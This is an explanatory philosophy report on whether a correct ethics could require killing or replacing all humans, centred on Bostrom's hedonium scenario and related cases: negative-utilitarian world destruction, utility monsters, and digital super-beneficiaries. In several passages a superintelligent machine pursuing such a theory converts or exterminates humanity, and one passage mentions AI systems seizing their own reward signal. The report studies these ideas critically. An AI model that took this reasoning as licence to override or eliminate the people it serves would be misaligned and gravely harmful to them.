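# Whether the morally right action could be very harmful to humans, and whether human bias hides it

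## What does it mean for the right action to be very harmful to humans?

This report examines the hypothesis that the correct ethics, whatever it turns out to be, might require actions that are very bad for humans, including actions that kill all of them, and that biases in human judgement might stop people from noticing. It is natural to expect instead that a correct ethics would be good for humanity, or at worst inconvenient.

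The best-known example is a passage in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Haggstrom, 2014) quotes and criticises. Suppose that an act is right only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. Suppose also that someone builds a machine far more intelligent than any human and gives it the goal of doing what is right. The machine would look for the most efficient way to produce pleasure. That is very unlikely to involve running human brains, since they do many things besides feeling good. The machine would instead convert everything within reach, including humans, into hedonium, which is matter arranged to yield as much pleasure as possible, usually pictured as vast numbers of very simple minds in constant bliss. The machine matters here only because it has enough power to carry out the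 plan, and a human ruler with the same power and moral theory would face the same conclusion.

### Four claims

It is easy to run several claims together when discussing this example:

- The correct ethics could require great harm to humans.
- The correct ethics probably does require it.
- People resist this conclusion because of bias.
- People should act on it.

The claim that ethics *could* require the harm is modest. Someone who thinks Bostrom's pleasure-maximising theory is almost certainly false, but gives it a one in fifty chance of being correct, already accepts this claim. Haggstrom is inclined to believe that objective morality doesn't exist, but he treats the scenario as a serious worry about building a machine to follow it.

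Someone can believe that ethics probably requires the harm without believing that bias explains why people resist that conclusion. People might reject it after careful thought and simply be mistaken. Or they might see that it is correct and refuse it because they want to live, which is not an error of judgement. Finding bias would not show that the conclusion is true, either. Bias could explain most of the resistance to a false conclusion, just as a nervous flyer's fear of boarding a plane can be irrational on a day when the plane really does have a fault. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, an essay on where human psychology departs from utilitarian theory, leaves open at the start whether a clash shows a problem with the theory or with the intuitions.

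Even supposing the theory is correct, Bostrom would not fully act on its conclusion. He would rather set aside the Milky Way as a preserve for humans and other animals and their descendants, and let the remaining hundred billion or so galaxies go to pleasure. This would give up only a tiny fraction of the possible pleasure, and he thinks the choice is consistent with placing great weight on morality. Haggstrom disagrees. The other galaxies go to pleasure either way, so the decision only concerns the Milky Way, where it might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If the theory is correct, choosing the preserve would be many orders of magnitude worse than anything anyone has done on Earth. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because under the theory the size of the loss matters, not what fraction of the total it is. Yet Haggstrom also prefers the preserve, and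 says he does not know what he would do, even supposing the theory is correct.

### Right, good and the sum of well-being

Much of the vocabulary for this subject goes back to Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1907; first published 1874). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* treats the book as in many ways the culmination of classical utilitarianism, the tradition of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. Sidgwick ties "right" to a dictate or imperative of reason, and contrasts this with views that present the moral ideal as attractive. This report uses "right" for actions that someone may or should do, and "good" and "better" for outcomes. It may still be wrong to bring about a better outcome.

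Impartial value is the value an outcome has when every being's interests count equally. Sidgwick held it to be self-evident that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there are special grounds for expecting more good in one case than in the other. From this point of view, nobody's interests get extra weight, including the speaker's own. Sidgwick also held that a rational being has a duty to aim at good generally and not merely at a part of it. From these two claims he derived the principle of benevolence that each person must regard anyone else's good as much as his own.

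This principle doesn't mention humans. Sidgwick thought it arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being, and he thought that the date at which someone lives makes no difference to the value of their happiness. He did expect the principle to favor humans. He wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be, from a utilitarian point of view, "the greatest of conceivable crimes". But he made this conditional on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. Elsewhere he wrote that the mere existence of human organisms, even for eternity, did not seem to him desirable in any way. He valued the consciousness that goes with it. Sidgwick did not consider beings that are much happier than humans and need fewer resources to sustain. If such beings could exist, his reason for keeping humanity going would weaken, and it might count against humanity.

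An act harms someone, in the sense used here, if it leaves them with less well-being than they would otherwise have had. *Types of Utilitarianism* (Chappell et al.) uses "well-being" for what is good *for* someone, as distinct from what is good as such. A person could coherently think it good that a murderer suffers, precisely because the suffering is bad for him. An act can therefore be both right and very harmful to someone, because its rightness may depend on everyone's good, not only on the good of the person harmed.

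Hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for a being, and suffering the only thing bad in itself. The total view is that one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of well-being. Here are two possible populations, with invented numbers:

| | Inhabitants | Well-being of each | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1,000 humans | 80 | 80,000 | 80 |
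| World B | 100,000 simple minds | 1 | 100,000 | 1 |

On the total view, World B is better by 20,000 units, even with the humans' entire 80,000 units counted as a loss. Hedonism affects this result through the well-being it assigns to each individual. If pleasure is all that matters, a mind that feels a little pleasure and nothing else gets a positive number, whereas someone who thinks a good life needs friendship or knowledge might give it a zero. Ranking the worlds by average well-being instead of the total would reverse the result. Sidgwick saw that utilitarians had to choose between the two and chose the total. He wrote that, strictly, population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness reaches its maximum, even if the average falls.

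Even if World B is better than World A, it does not follow that anyone should turn A into B. That conclusion also requires a principle about action, such as total hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of pleasure minus suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides the classical form of this theory into eleven claims and points out that most pairs of them are logically independent. A critic can therefore reject some of the claims and keep others, for example by rejecting hedonism but keeping the total view, or the reverse.

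Someone can also accept every number in the table but add a constraint, a moral rule that forbids some acts, such as killing, even when they would lead to a better outcome. They can regret that World A exists instead of World B and still think it wrong to kill a thousand people to replace A with B. The word "correct" in the hypothesis is also open to challenge because it suggests moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants, though the hypothesis may not need it.

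### Three degrees of harm

"Very harmful" covers a wide range of cases, the mildest of which is ordinary sacrifice, where people give up money, comfort or occasionally their lives for the greater good of others. Chappell and colleagues describe a woman named Sophie who can save nobody, save 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or save 1,000 at even greater sacrifice. Under the strictest form of utilitarianism, only saving all 1,000 is right. Sidgwick conceded that utilitarianism requires such sacrifices more strictly than common sense does.

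The permanent loss of humanity's prospects is much worse. Humans survive, but they lose most of what they and their descendants could have enjoyed or achieved. Confining humanity to one small planet forever, so that happier beings can use everything else, would be a harm of this degree. (Bostrom's preserve is a mild case at most, since a galaxy has room for civilisations that last billions of years.) Utilitarians usually cite the total view as a reason *against* such losses. Chappell and colleagues infer from it that reducing existential risks, which threaten the enormous well-being of future generations, is one of the main moral issues of our time. But on this view the future matters because of how much well-being it contains, and that well-being need not be human. If other beings would fill the future with more of it, the same reasoning favours leaving the future to them.

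The most extreme case is the death of every human, as in Bostrom's example. This differs from the familiar objection that utilitarianism is too demanding, although it can look like a more extreme version of it. That objection concerns what an agent has to give up, normally for the benefit of other people, as when Sophie loses and a thousand strangers live. If every human dies, no human benefits, and most of the dead don't make a sacrifice in the ordinary sense, because someone else decides for them.

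Philosophers who find utilitarianism too demanding often soften it. Satisficing utilitarianism holds that an act is right if it produces *enough* well-being. If 80,000 units is enough, then leaving the humans of World A alone is right, but so is replacing them, since 100,000 is also enough. Scalar utilitarianism drops the sharp line between right and wrong and holds only that the more well-being an act promotes, the more moral reason there is to do it. There is then still more reason to replace the humans than to spare them. Both versions remove the duty to kill everyone, but neither makes the killing wrong. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong needs a moral constraint or a different account of which outcome is better.

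### Cases in which the verdict turned against people

Philosophers have known for decades that simple moral theories can imply that a very harmful act is right. Knutsson (2019) traces one such case to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own view that no amount of good can counterbalance certain evils. R. N. Smart published the English version three years later in *Negative Utilitarianism*, as an objection to Karl Popper's proposal that ethics should demand the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is certain to reduce suffering. Negative utilitarianism therefore gives the ruler a duty to use it, an act Smart thought plainly wicked.

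Smart also noticed that a standard utilitarian defence fails in this case. Utilitarians can usually explain why killing or tyranny is wrong by pointing to the misery that follows in the long run, but what he called the "benevolent world-exploder" would leave no one alive to suffer it.

Smart believed that ordinary utilitarianism does better, because it counts the happiness that the weapon would destroy. This is true if nothing replaces the people killed. Knutsson quotes Dale Jamieson's 1984 description of what Jamieson called the Replacement Argument, that a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive as long as equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived take their place. In Knutsson's own version, the replacements can be genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines, and total future well-being need only be slightly greater. Bostrom's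 scenario has the same structure, with a far larger gain in well-being. According to Knutsson, academic writers have barely mentioned the replacement case since 1984, but have kept citing Smart's ruler as a reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism.

Robert Nozick reached a related result in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a case that doesn't stipulate any deaths. He imagines "utility monsters" who gain enormously more from any sacrifice by others than those others lose (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Robert Nozick Utility Monsters and Experience Machines*, 2019). A single such being could have a claim on everyone's resources, and nothing in the description rules out sacrificing people's lives.

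Smart and Nozick offered their cases as objections, arguing that the theory is false because it implies something monstrous. The hypothesis that the right action could be very harmful to humans depends on taking seriously the option of keeping the theory and accepting the implication. Sidgwick left some room for that option when he warned that custom and general consent can give a moral rule a "merely illusory air of self-evidence". A few utilitarians have partly accepted such implications. Torbjörn Tännsjö, in a passage that Knutsson translates from Swedish, welcomes humans stepping down in favour of wiser and happier successors, and pictures a night sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". He may have a peaceful and gradual handover in mind, and Knutsson knows of no place where he endorses killing. Under total hedonistic utilitarianism, though, the method of replacement matters only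 through its effect on the sum of pleasure minus pain.

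## How could maximising happiness lead to a universe of minimal wireheaded minds?

The argument that leads to Bostrom's hedonium is short, and many people accept several of its premises without any thought of replacing humanity. It has six:

1. Pleasure is the only thing good in itself for a being, and suffering the only thing bad in itself.
2. The pleasure and suffering of different beings add up to a single sum.
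3. Resources such as energy and matter are limited.
4. Simple artificial minds can feel pleasure.
5. Such minds yield more pleasure per unit of resource than humans do.
6. The right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of pleasure minus suffering.

Suppose an agent can decide how to use all the energy and matter within reach, and the right act is the one that produces the most total pleasure. Energy that keeps one being alive is not available for another, so total pleasure is greatest when all the energy goes to whatever turns it into pleasure most efficiently. Simple artificial minds do this better than humans. The agent should therefore build those minds and stop supplying humans, whose bodies also contain matter it could use. Humans would die even if the agent had no hostility towards them, because their energy would produce more pleasure elsewhere.

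The minds are minimal because memory, language and eyesight take energy to run, and a mind that feels the same pleasure without them uses less. They are wireheaded because the usual causes of pleasure also take resources. A good dinner, for example, needs a farm and a cook. If pleasure is the only good, the dinner has no value beyond the experience and its effects, so an agent maximising happiness can produce the experience directly. The minds fill the universe because a larger sum of pleasure is always better, so the agent keeps making more of them.

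The premises leave out some practical conditions. The agent must have enough power, and the humans must not be more useful to it alive, for example as maintenance workers.

### The origin of wireheading

The idea of producing pleasure by direct stimulation of the brain comes from laboratory work on rats. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner published experiments in which rats could press a lever to send electric current into the septal area and other regions of their own brains. The rats pressed it over and over and neglected food. Researchers tried similar stimulation on humans in the 1960s. The word "wirehead" comes from the science fiction writer Larry Niven. In his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, a wirehead is someone with an implant that stimulates the brain's pleasure centre, and most wireheads die because they stop looking after themselves. Computer scientists later borrowed the term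 for an AI system that takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task its designers meant to reward. This is a different idea from the one in the hedonium argument, because such a system need not feel anything.

The rats worked for the current, but it is less clear whether they enjoyed it. Olds and Milner's title uses the term "positive reinforcement", which describes behaviour. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, written by one of the scientists involved, describes how a research group stopped treating wanting a reward and liking it as the same thing after studying food reward in rats. About 30 years of animal results and 15 years of human results now support the distinction. Wanting and liking also seem to depend on different brain systems. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and Robinson, who attribute wanting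 to large, robust systems that include dopamine, and liking to smaller, more fragile systems that do not depend on it.

Someone who filled a universe with stimulated reward circuits could copy the wrong circuit and create vast numbers of minds that crave something and never enjoy it. By the builder's own standard, that result would be worthless, or worse if craving is unpleasant. But this would be an engineering mistake, and it would not make any of the six premises false.

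### What Bostrom said about hedonium

EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits the term "hedonium" to Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). Shulman paired it with "dolorium", computing hardware that produces the most pain per unit of energy. He noted that the Sun emits many orders of magnitude more energy than all life on Earth uses, and that animal nervous systems use only part of the energy used by life. If a civilisation spread through the galaxy and used even a modest share of its resources for hedonium or dolorium, the pleasure and pain of all humans and animals would be a negligible part of the total.

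Bostrom used the word "hedonium" two years later in *Superintelligence*. Chapter 13 considers what goal to give a superintelligent machine, and one candidate is to do what is morally right. Bostrom worried that this asks too much of people, so he also considered a milder goal, which is to do what humanity would want after thinking it through, as long as the act is morally permissible. How much milder this is depends on which ethical theory is true. If morality consists of a few basic constraints, many acts are permissible and the machine can choose among them according to human wishes. But those wishes make almost no difference if only the act with the best consequences is permissible. Bostrom illustrates this with the hedonium scenario. If total hedonistic utilitarianism is true, even the milder machine would be permitted to do only what produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain,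 which would probably kill everyone.

Bostrom added that people would lose both the rest of their normal lives and the much longer and richer lives that a friendly superintelligence could have given them. This is a reason for humans to dislike the outcome, but it has little weight within the theory, because those longer lives would also use energy that could produce more happiness as hedonium.

Bostrom's most detailed description comes from an earlier chapter of the same book. A collection of quotations also files the passage under his *Science AMA series* (2014), a Reddit Q&A. The machine would leave out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require. It might simulate only reward circuitry, without memory, perception, planning or language. It might model the circuits coarsely, without individual neurons, or look up stored results instead of repeating common computations. It might also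 let many minds share most of the same machinery. Bostrom thought such shortcuts could greatly increase the pleasure produced from a given amount of resources.

In the book, he said it was unclear how desirable this would be. He also warned that it could go badly wrong if the machine had a mistaken criterion for pleasure, because it might cut away something essential and fill the universe with computations that feel nothing.

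### Happiness per watt

The argument depends mostly on the efficiency premise, as an example with invented numbers shows. A person enjoys 1 unit of happiness per hour and needs 2,000 watts for food, housing, transport and so on. A minimal mind enjoys only 0.1 units per hour but runs on 0.01 watts. The total power available is 20,000 watts.

| | Happiness per hour, each | Watts, each | Number on 20,000 watts | Total per hour |
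|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Minimal minds | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |

Each minimal mind is a tenth as happy as a person but needs only 1/200,000 of the power, so the same power budget yields 20,000 times as much happiness. Maximising total happiness means giving all the power to whichever kind of being produces the most happiness per watt, and an individual's happiness matters only as part of that ratio. A person produces 0.0005 units per watt, while a minimal mind produces 10.

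By this measure, killing the ten people to free their power would lose little happiness compared with what the minimal minds would produce. If each person had another 50 years to live, the ten would lose about 4.4 million units in total, even counting the hours they sleep, and the minimal minds would make up for that in about 22 hours.

Nobody knows whether such minds would feel anything, but their expected happiness could be higher than the people's even if they probably wouldn't. If there is a 1% chance that they would, their expected happiness falls from 200,000 units per hour to 2,000, which is still 200 times what the people provide. At a chance of one in a thousand, it is still 20 times as much. The two options tie only at a chance of one in 20,000, and few people could justify being that sure that simple minds feel nothing.

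This calculation assumes that the agent should maximise *expected* happiness. Either all minds of this design feel pleasure or none do. If the chance that they do is 1%, the agent would kill everyone despite a 99% chance that the resulting universe would contain no happiness. Someone could accept all six premises as a description of what is best when the facts are known and still refuse this gamble. The large ratio outweighs the doubt only if gambles of this kind are acceptable.

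### Why digital minds might gain more from resources than humans

The figures above are invented, so they can't show that artificial minds would be more efficient. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argued that they would be. They called a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources a "super-beneficiary". Nozick's utility monster is roughly such a being, but they replaced his term because it is pejorative. Unlike Nozick, they asked how someone might build one.

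One reason is that software is easy to copy. A human takes nine months to gestate and years to grow up, whereas a digital mind can exist as an adult as soon as there is hardware to run it. A few digital minds could become an enormous population within a fraction of a human lifetime. Copying also makes minds easy to discard, since an owner can delete an old one and run the newest version on the same machine. Shulman and Bostrom thought this could lead to very large numbers of short lives, which might itself be bad for the minds.

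Digital minds may also need fewer resources than people. They need no housing or transport in the ordinary sense, and they don't suffer from disease, pollution or old age. Shulman and Bostrom imagined that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life for the same energy. This figure is hypothetical, not an estimate, and it is tiny compared with the factor of 200,000 in the example above. But even if digital minds were only a tenth as happy as people, maximising happiness would still favour using the energy for them.

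Computer chips cycle millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind with human-like abilities might think thousands or even millions of times faster than a human and live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. But running faster takes more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expected speed to rise roughly in proportion to spending at low speeds, with further gains becoming more expensive near the limits of technology. If doubling a mind's speed doubles its power use, happiness per watt stays the same. Speed lets a single individual experience a great deal of well-being quickly, which matters under theories that count only beings who already exist. It matters much less to the hedonium argument, because running more minds could produce the same total happiness.

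The benefit of running a mind faster also depends on whether a pleasure that feels longer is worth more. Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* examines this question, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists it as open. If only clock time counts, a fast mind gains nothing from its speed.

The remaining reasons concern pleasure itself. Human pleasure evolved because it encouraged behaviour that led to more offspring. Hunger limits how much people enjoy food, and boredom and tolerance weaken most repeated pleasures. An engineer could leave these limits out. More speculatively, digital minds might feel pleasures more intense than any a human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom gave an evolutionary argument for this. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, but no meal or sex act can gain it as many so quickly.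 Natural selection would therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. An engineer would not be bound by this, and could perhaps make pleasures as intense as the worst torments.

Some writers doubt that off-the-scale bliss is possible. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* suggests that if people mainly act to satisfy bothersome needs, there may be nothing better than perfect contentment. Knutsson likewise defends the idea that a completely undisturbed experience is the ceiling of pleasure, and notes a similar claim in Epicurus. But the hedonium argument doesn't need extreme bliss. In a reply to Shulman's 2012 essay, Knutsson points out that hedonistic utilitarians want the greatest sum of pleasure, which might come from many mild pleasures instead of a few intense ones. Hedonium might therefore be more like a universe of mild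 contentment than the universe in ecstasy that people usually picture.

The minds might not be small, either. Shulman and Bostrom considered how well-being changes as minds get bigger and need more resources. If well-being grows more slowly than the resources needed, the best use of those resources is an enormous number of tiny minds. If it grows faster, the best use is a few gigantic ones. Humans lose out in both cases. Human-sized minds would be the best choice only if something special happens at about the size of a human brain, which would be a suspicious coincidence. Even then, much of the human brain would be unnecessary. For example, a large part of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem no less aware than anyone else.

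Shulman and Bostrom wrote that, on a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries exist, humans should hand over all resources to them and, if no longer useful, perish. They did not endorse this view.

### What happens without each premise

Rejecting the view that pleasure is the only good removes the wireheading and probably the minimal minds, but it doesn't save humans if their replacements also do better on the new measure of well-being. A mind that feels only bliss might be worth little to someone who also values friendship and knowledge, as Nozick's experience machine is meant to show. But digital minds could have those goods too. Shulman and Bostrom suggested building minds that sustain more and deeper friendships than humans can, over much longer periods. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, it may be even easier to supply. They imagined a mind that wants at least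 fourteen stars to exist, though on some versions of this view such a desire wouldn't count.

The claim that pleasures add up is easier to challenge. Shulman wrote of "hedons per joule", but Knutsson objected that nobody has explained what a hedon is. He likened comparing hedons per joule to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which has no answer until someone defines a unit of each. One proposal is to count the smallest differences in pleasure that a subject can notice. But Knutsson writes that a machine built to register as many such differences as possible may strike some people as having more or less cheated.

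*The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends the more optimistic view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. This would help, but it may not be enough to let us add pleasures together. Temperature is also a single dimension, and two baths at 20 degrees do not add up to one at 40. Without addition, the table above would show two million small pleasures, each smaller than a person's, and no total of 200,000. But most people think it better to relieve two headaches than one equally bad headache, so they seem to be adding something, even if they couldn't say in what units.

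The argument assumes that resources are limited. If they were unlimited, the agent could make as much hedonium as it liked and leave humans alone. The assumption is hard to reject, since in Bostrom's scenario the machine uses up everything it can reach.

If only biological brains can feel, hedonium made of computer chips is worthless. *Which Computations Do I Care About?* retells the usual defence of artificial feeling, a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that behave exactly the same. It would be strange if the person's experience vanished abruptly at some point, or faded without the person noticing, so the finished silicon brain probably feels what the original did. This supports feeling in a silicon copy of an entire human brain, but it is little evidence about anything simpler. Human life as people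 know it wouldn't be safe even if only biological brains could feel. A human brain uses roughly 20 watts, so if a brain in a vat could be as happy as the person in the example, who uses 2,000 watts, it would be a hundred times more efficient.

If humans were the most efficient source of pleasure, the agent should fill the universe with humans instead. Their lives might not be good, since the theory ranks outcomes by total pleasure and would still face the Repugnant Conclusion. If nobody has a duty to produce the greatest total, the hedonium universe could still be the better outcome, but people would be free to decline to bring it about.

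### Can a cheap mind feel much?

A mind has to be very simple to produce happiness very efficiently, but the simpler it is, the less reason there is to think that it feels anything.

There is presumably some minimum amount of computation that an experience requires. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, assumes that a suitably programmed computer can have experiences, but says that the work of a single logic gate or memory cell is far too simple to produce one. He says experiences depend on large numbers of such operations, but doesn't say how many. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of consciousness, when made precise enough to apply to computers, seem to allow extremely small systems to be conscious. This is weaker support for tiny conscious minds than it seems, because if a theory implies that a trivial program is conscious, many people would conclude that the theory has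 left something out.

In *Hedonium's semantic problem*, Armstrong (2015) raises a different worry, that a process whose symbols correspond to nothing real may lack something an ordinary mind has. If so, copying descriptions of happy states across the universe might create no happiness. Wireheaded minds would be especially prone to this problem because they have no contact with a world their states could be about. The problem seems more serious for complex feelings, such as pride in a child, than for a simple pleasant sensation, which may not need to be about anything.

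One of these worries may be correct, and pleasure may require far more machinery than Bostrom's description suggests. In the invented example, the minimal mind uses 0.01 watts. If it still felt 0.1 units of happiness, its power use could rise to 200 watts, ten times what a human brain uses, before it produced as little happiness per watt as a person. A high minimum power requirement would make hedonium much less dense with pleasure, and perhaps more like a universe of contented animals, but it would not make humans the best use of the energy.

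Doubt about whether a simple mind feels anything limits how far the builder should simplify it. Suppose cutting a mind's power use to a tenth lets the same budget support ten times as many minds. If each mind's happiness stays the same but the chance that it feels anything falls from 1% to less than 0.1%, the cut lowers the expected total. So even someone who fully accepts the argument shouldn't build the simplest thing that might conceivably feel pleasure. They should stop at the point where further cuts would reduce the chance of feeling by a larger factor than they increase the number of minds, though nobody currently knows where that point is.

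### Do a billion identical copies count a billion times?

The most efficient way to make many happy minds is to design one and copy it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a machine that records one minute of a digital mind's ecstasy and replays it forever. Copies and replays add to total happiness only if each one produces a new experience.

In 2006, Bostrom asked whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce two experiences or only one. He called the first view Duplication and the second Unification. If Unification is true, a billion identical blissful minds contain no more pleasure than one does, and the two million minds in the example yield 0.1 units an hour instead of 200,000.

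Bostrom argued for Duplication partly from ethics. On Unification, making an exact copy of a brain in agony creates no extra pain, so pain would be no reason to object to it. Torturing someone would also add no pain if an exact copy of their resulting brain state existed in a distant galaxy. If the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thought likely from the cosmological data, random processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone does. On Unification, no one could then ever cause a new pain or pleasure.

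His other argument is that if Unification were true, people could learn nothing from measurements. Astronomers measure the background radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some unlucky observers will get a faulty reading of 3.1. Readings are still good evidence, because far more observers get the correct one. But under Unification, each possible experience exists only once, however many observers have it, so the faulty readings are as common as the correct ones.

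The only defender of Unification that Bostrom could find was Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains on an operating table, receiving the same inputs. A surgeon swaps their parts piece by piece until all the matter has changed places. Zuboff argued that you end up on the other side of the table without moving across it at any moment, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom answered that there are two matching streams of experience throughout, whatever one says about which person is which. This seems right. The case raises a puzzle about personal identity but doesn't show that there is only one experience.

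Bruno (2008), a participant in an online discussion of the paper, objected that the argument from an infinite universe is "wishful thinking". A view can have terrible consequences for ethics and still be true. Bostrom can partly answer this, because he holds that Duplication gets part of its meaning from its consequences for ethics and knowledge, and that without them the dispute might be merely about words. But if defenders of hedonium may reject Unification because its ethical consequences are unacceptable, critics of hedonium can ask why they may not reject the argument for it on the same grounds. The argument from evidence avoids this difficulty and is probably the better reason to accept Duplication.

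Even on Duplication, counting minds takes some care. Bostrom imagined splitting every wire and component of a computer running a mind lengthwise with a layer of insulation. He argued that a second mind appears when the insulation goes in, because only then could the two halves respond differently to different inputs. This is in tension with his later suggestion that many hedonium minds might share most of their machinery, since identical minds that share most of their parts may not be separate enough to count as two. He also argued that a computer with unreliable components could produce a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85 of a mind, without the experience feeling any different. A builder who used error-prone chips to save power might therefore produce less pleasure.

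Unification would not save humanity, however, because the builder could make every mind slightly different. Thirty independent yes-or-no variations are enough to make a billion distinct minds, and about 150 make 10⁴⁵, as long as each variation changes what the mind feels. The variations would add little to the resources each mind needs, except for the very simplest minds. In an infinite universe, where every possible experience already exists somewhere, the variations would add no new experiences. But human experiences would already exist elsewhere too, so on Unification killing every human on Earth would not remove any of them.

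## Which other moral views recommend outcomes that are bad for humans?

The hedonium argument works only if very simple machines can feel pleasure. Several other moral views also imply that the right action is terrible for humans, but they don't rely on that premise. Some favour an empty planet, and others favour successors who need not be happier than humans.

### A being that gains more from everything

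In Nozick's utility monster thought experiment, only the sum of well-being matters, and one being, the monster, gets far more well-being from resources than anyone else does, no matter how much it already has. Suppose an apple gives a person 1 unit of well-being and always gives the monster 100. Maximizing the sum then means giving the monster every apple, and everyone else starves. If the monster's enjoyment instead halved with each apple, it would get less than 1 unit from the eighth, so it should get seven apples and people should get the rest.

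The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the example misleading. To outweigh so many people, the monster's life would have to be millions of times better than that of a very well-off person, and he held that nobody can imagine such a life. This gives us a reason to distrust our feeling that feeding the monster would be wrong, but it doesn't change what the theory requires. The objection is also weaker against a large population of efficient digital minds, since no single one of them needs a life beyond human imagination.

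Theories that don't add up well-being can also favour a monster over everyone else. John Rawls's maximin rule, which he proposed for the basic institutions of a society, favours whatever is best for the worst-off. Suppose someone applied it to everything, and the worst-off being was a miserable creature that gained only a trace of well-being from each apple. The creature should then get every apple until other people were nearly as miserable. Giving the worst-off extra weight instead of absolute priority can avoid this, but then a happy monster's gains, if large enough, may outweigh everyone else's losses.

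### Minimising suffering

R. N. Smart's 1958 case of a ruler who painlessly destroys humanity rests on the premise that only suffering counts, so no amount of happiness can make up for any of it. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) discusses a more extreme case from David Pearce. The world has become a paradise, but people will still suffer mildly and briefly now and then, and someone can kill them all instantly and painlessly. If only suffering counts, killing them is right, even if the worst thing it prevents is a stubbed toe.

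Weaker versions of negative utilitarianism avoid this by giving happiness some weight. Suppose suffering counts ten times as much as happiness. A paradise with 1,000 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering then has a net value of 990, and killing everyone in it would be a great loss. But a world with nine units of happiness for every unit of suffering would still count as worse than no world at all, even though most people would be glad to live in it.

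Another reply is that killing everyone is a poor way to reduce suffering. Knutsson points out that if only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals to suffer and nobody left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again. If humans survived, they might also reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe, or at least cause less of it than the aliens who would otherwise settle there. But extinction would stop humans from spreading suffering beyond Earth. The reply may be correct, but it makes the wrongness of killing everyone depend on guesses about what would happen afterwards, including what aliens would do.

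### Killing and replacing everyone

Traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, permits killing everyone and replacing them if doing so would raise total well-being. Knutsson calls his version of this case Suboptimal Earth. The theory permits the killing even if Earth is already a paradise without suffering and the gain would be slight.

Traditional utilitarianism can even require killing humans when negative utilitarianism forbids it. Suppose humans would go on to have 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, while their replacements would have 200 of happiness and 110 of suffering. If these are the only two options, a traditional utilitarian should kill and replace the humans, since happiness minus suffering would be 90 instead of 80. A negative utilitarian should leave them alone, since replacing them would add 90 units of suffering.

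Knutsson finds the traditional utilitarian's killing more objectionable than the negative utilitarian's. People are most willing to accept killing when it prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to hurt others. Creating happier beings does not seem to him a sufficient reason to kill. This comparison helps negative utilitarians when the suffering is severe, but it helps them little in Pearce's paradise, where the people killed are neither in agony nor a threat to anyone.

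Utilitarians of both kinds can also reply that people do more good if they don't think like utilitarians from day to day. A good person would develop a firm unwillingness to kill, and so would never carry out either plan. Knutsson objects that the theory still implies that the killing would be right, whatever such a person would do. The best character for most people may also not be the best for a president or dictator who controls vast amounts of well-being. And if utilitarians should ever stop to calculate, they should do so when the stakes are this high.

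He holds that cases like these give no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism, and he expects the same result for prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse-off. He doesn't claim that the cases show negative utilitarianism to be correct, or that anyone should kill. He also doesn't try to settle which theory is more likely to favour killing everyone in real life. In the draft paper *Work in progress*, Knutsson defends only moderate acts that relate to extinction, such as arguing for less spending on space colonisation and more on preventing violence.

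### If every life contains more suffering than pleasure

Ordinary hedonistic utilitarianism can favour eliminating all sentient life without replacing it. Haggstrom imagines a superintelligence that finds that this theory is true and that every sentient being always has more suffering than pleasure over its life. Subtracting suffering from pleasure would then give a negative total for any world with sentient beings and zero for a world without them, so the machine would try to exterminate all sentient life.

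Haggstrom says that he and many other people report being mostly happy. He asks whether such reports are trustworthy, since evolution might have given people highly delusional views about their own happiness. This is weak evidence, because the possibility of a mistake doesn't show that people make it, or that they are actually unhappy on balance.

For a traditional utilitarian, killing everyone would be better than letting life continue if the sum of future well-being were negative, even if everyone alive today were happy. J. J. C. Smart thought that a traditional utilitarian would destroy the world only if he believed, like Schopenhauer, that most sentient beings are more miserable than happy. Knutsson points out that the weaker premise of a negative sum is enough.

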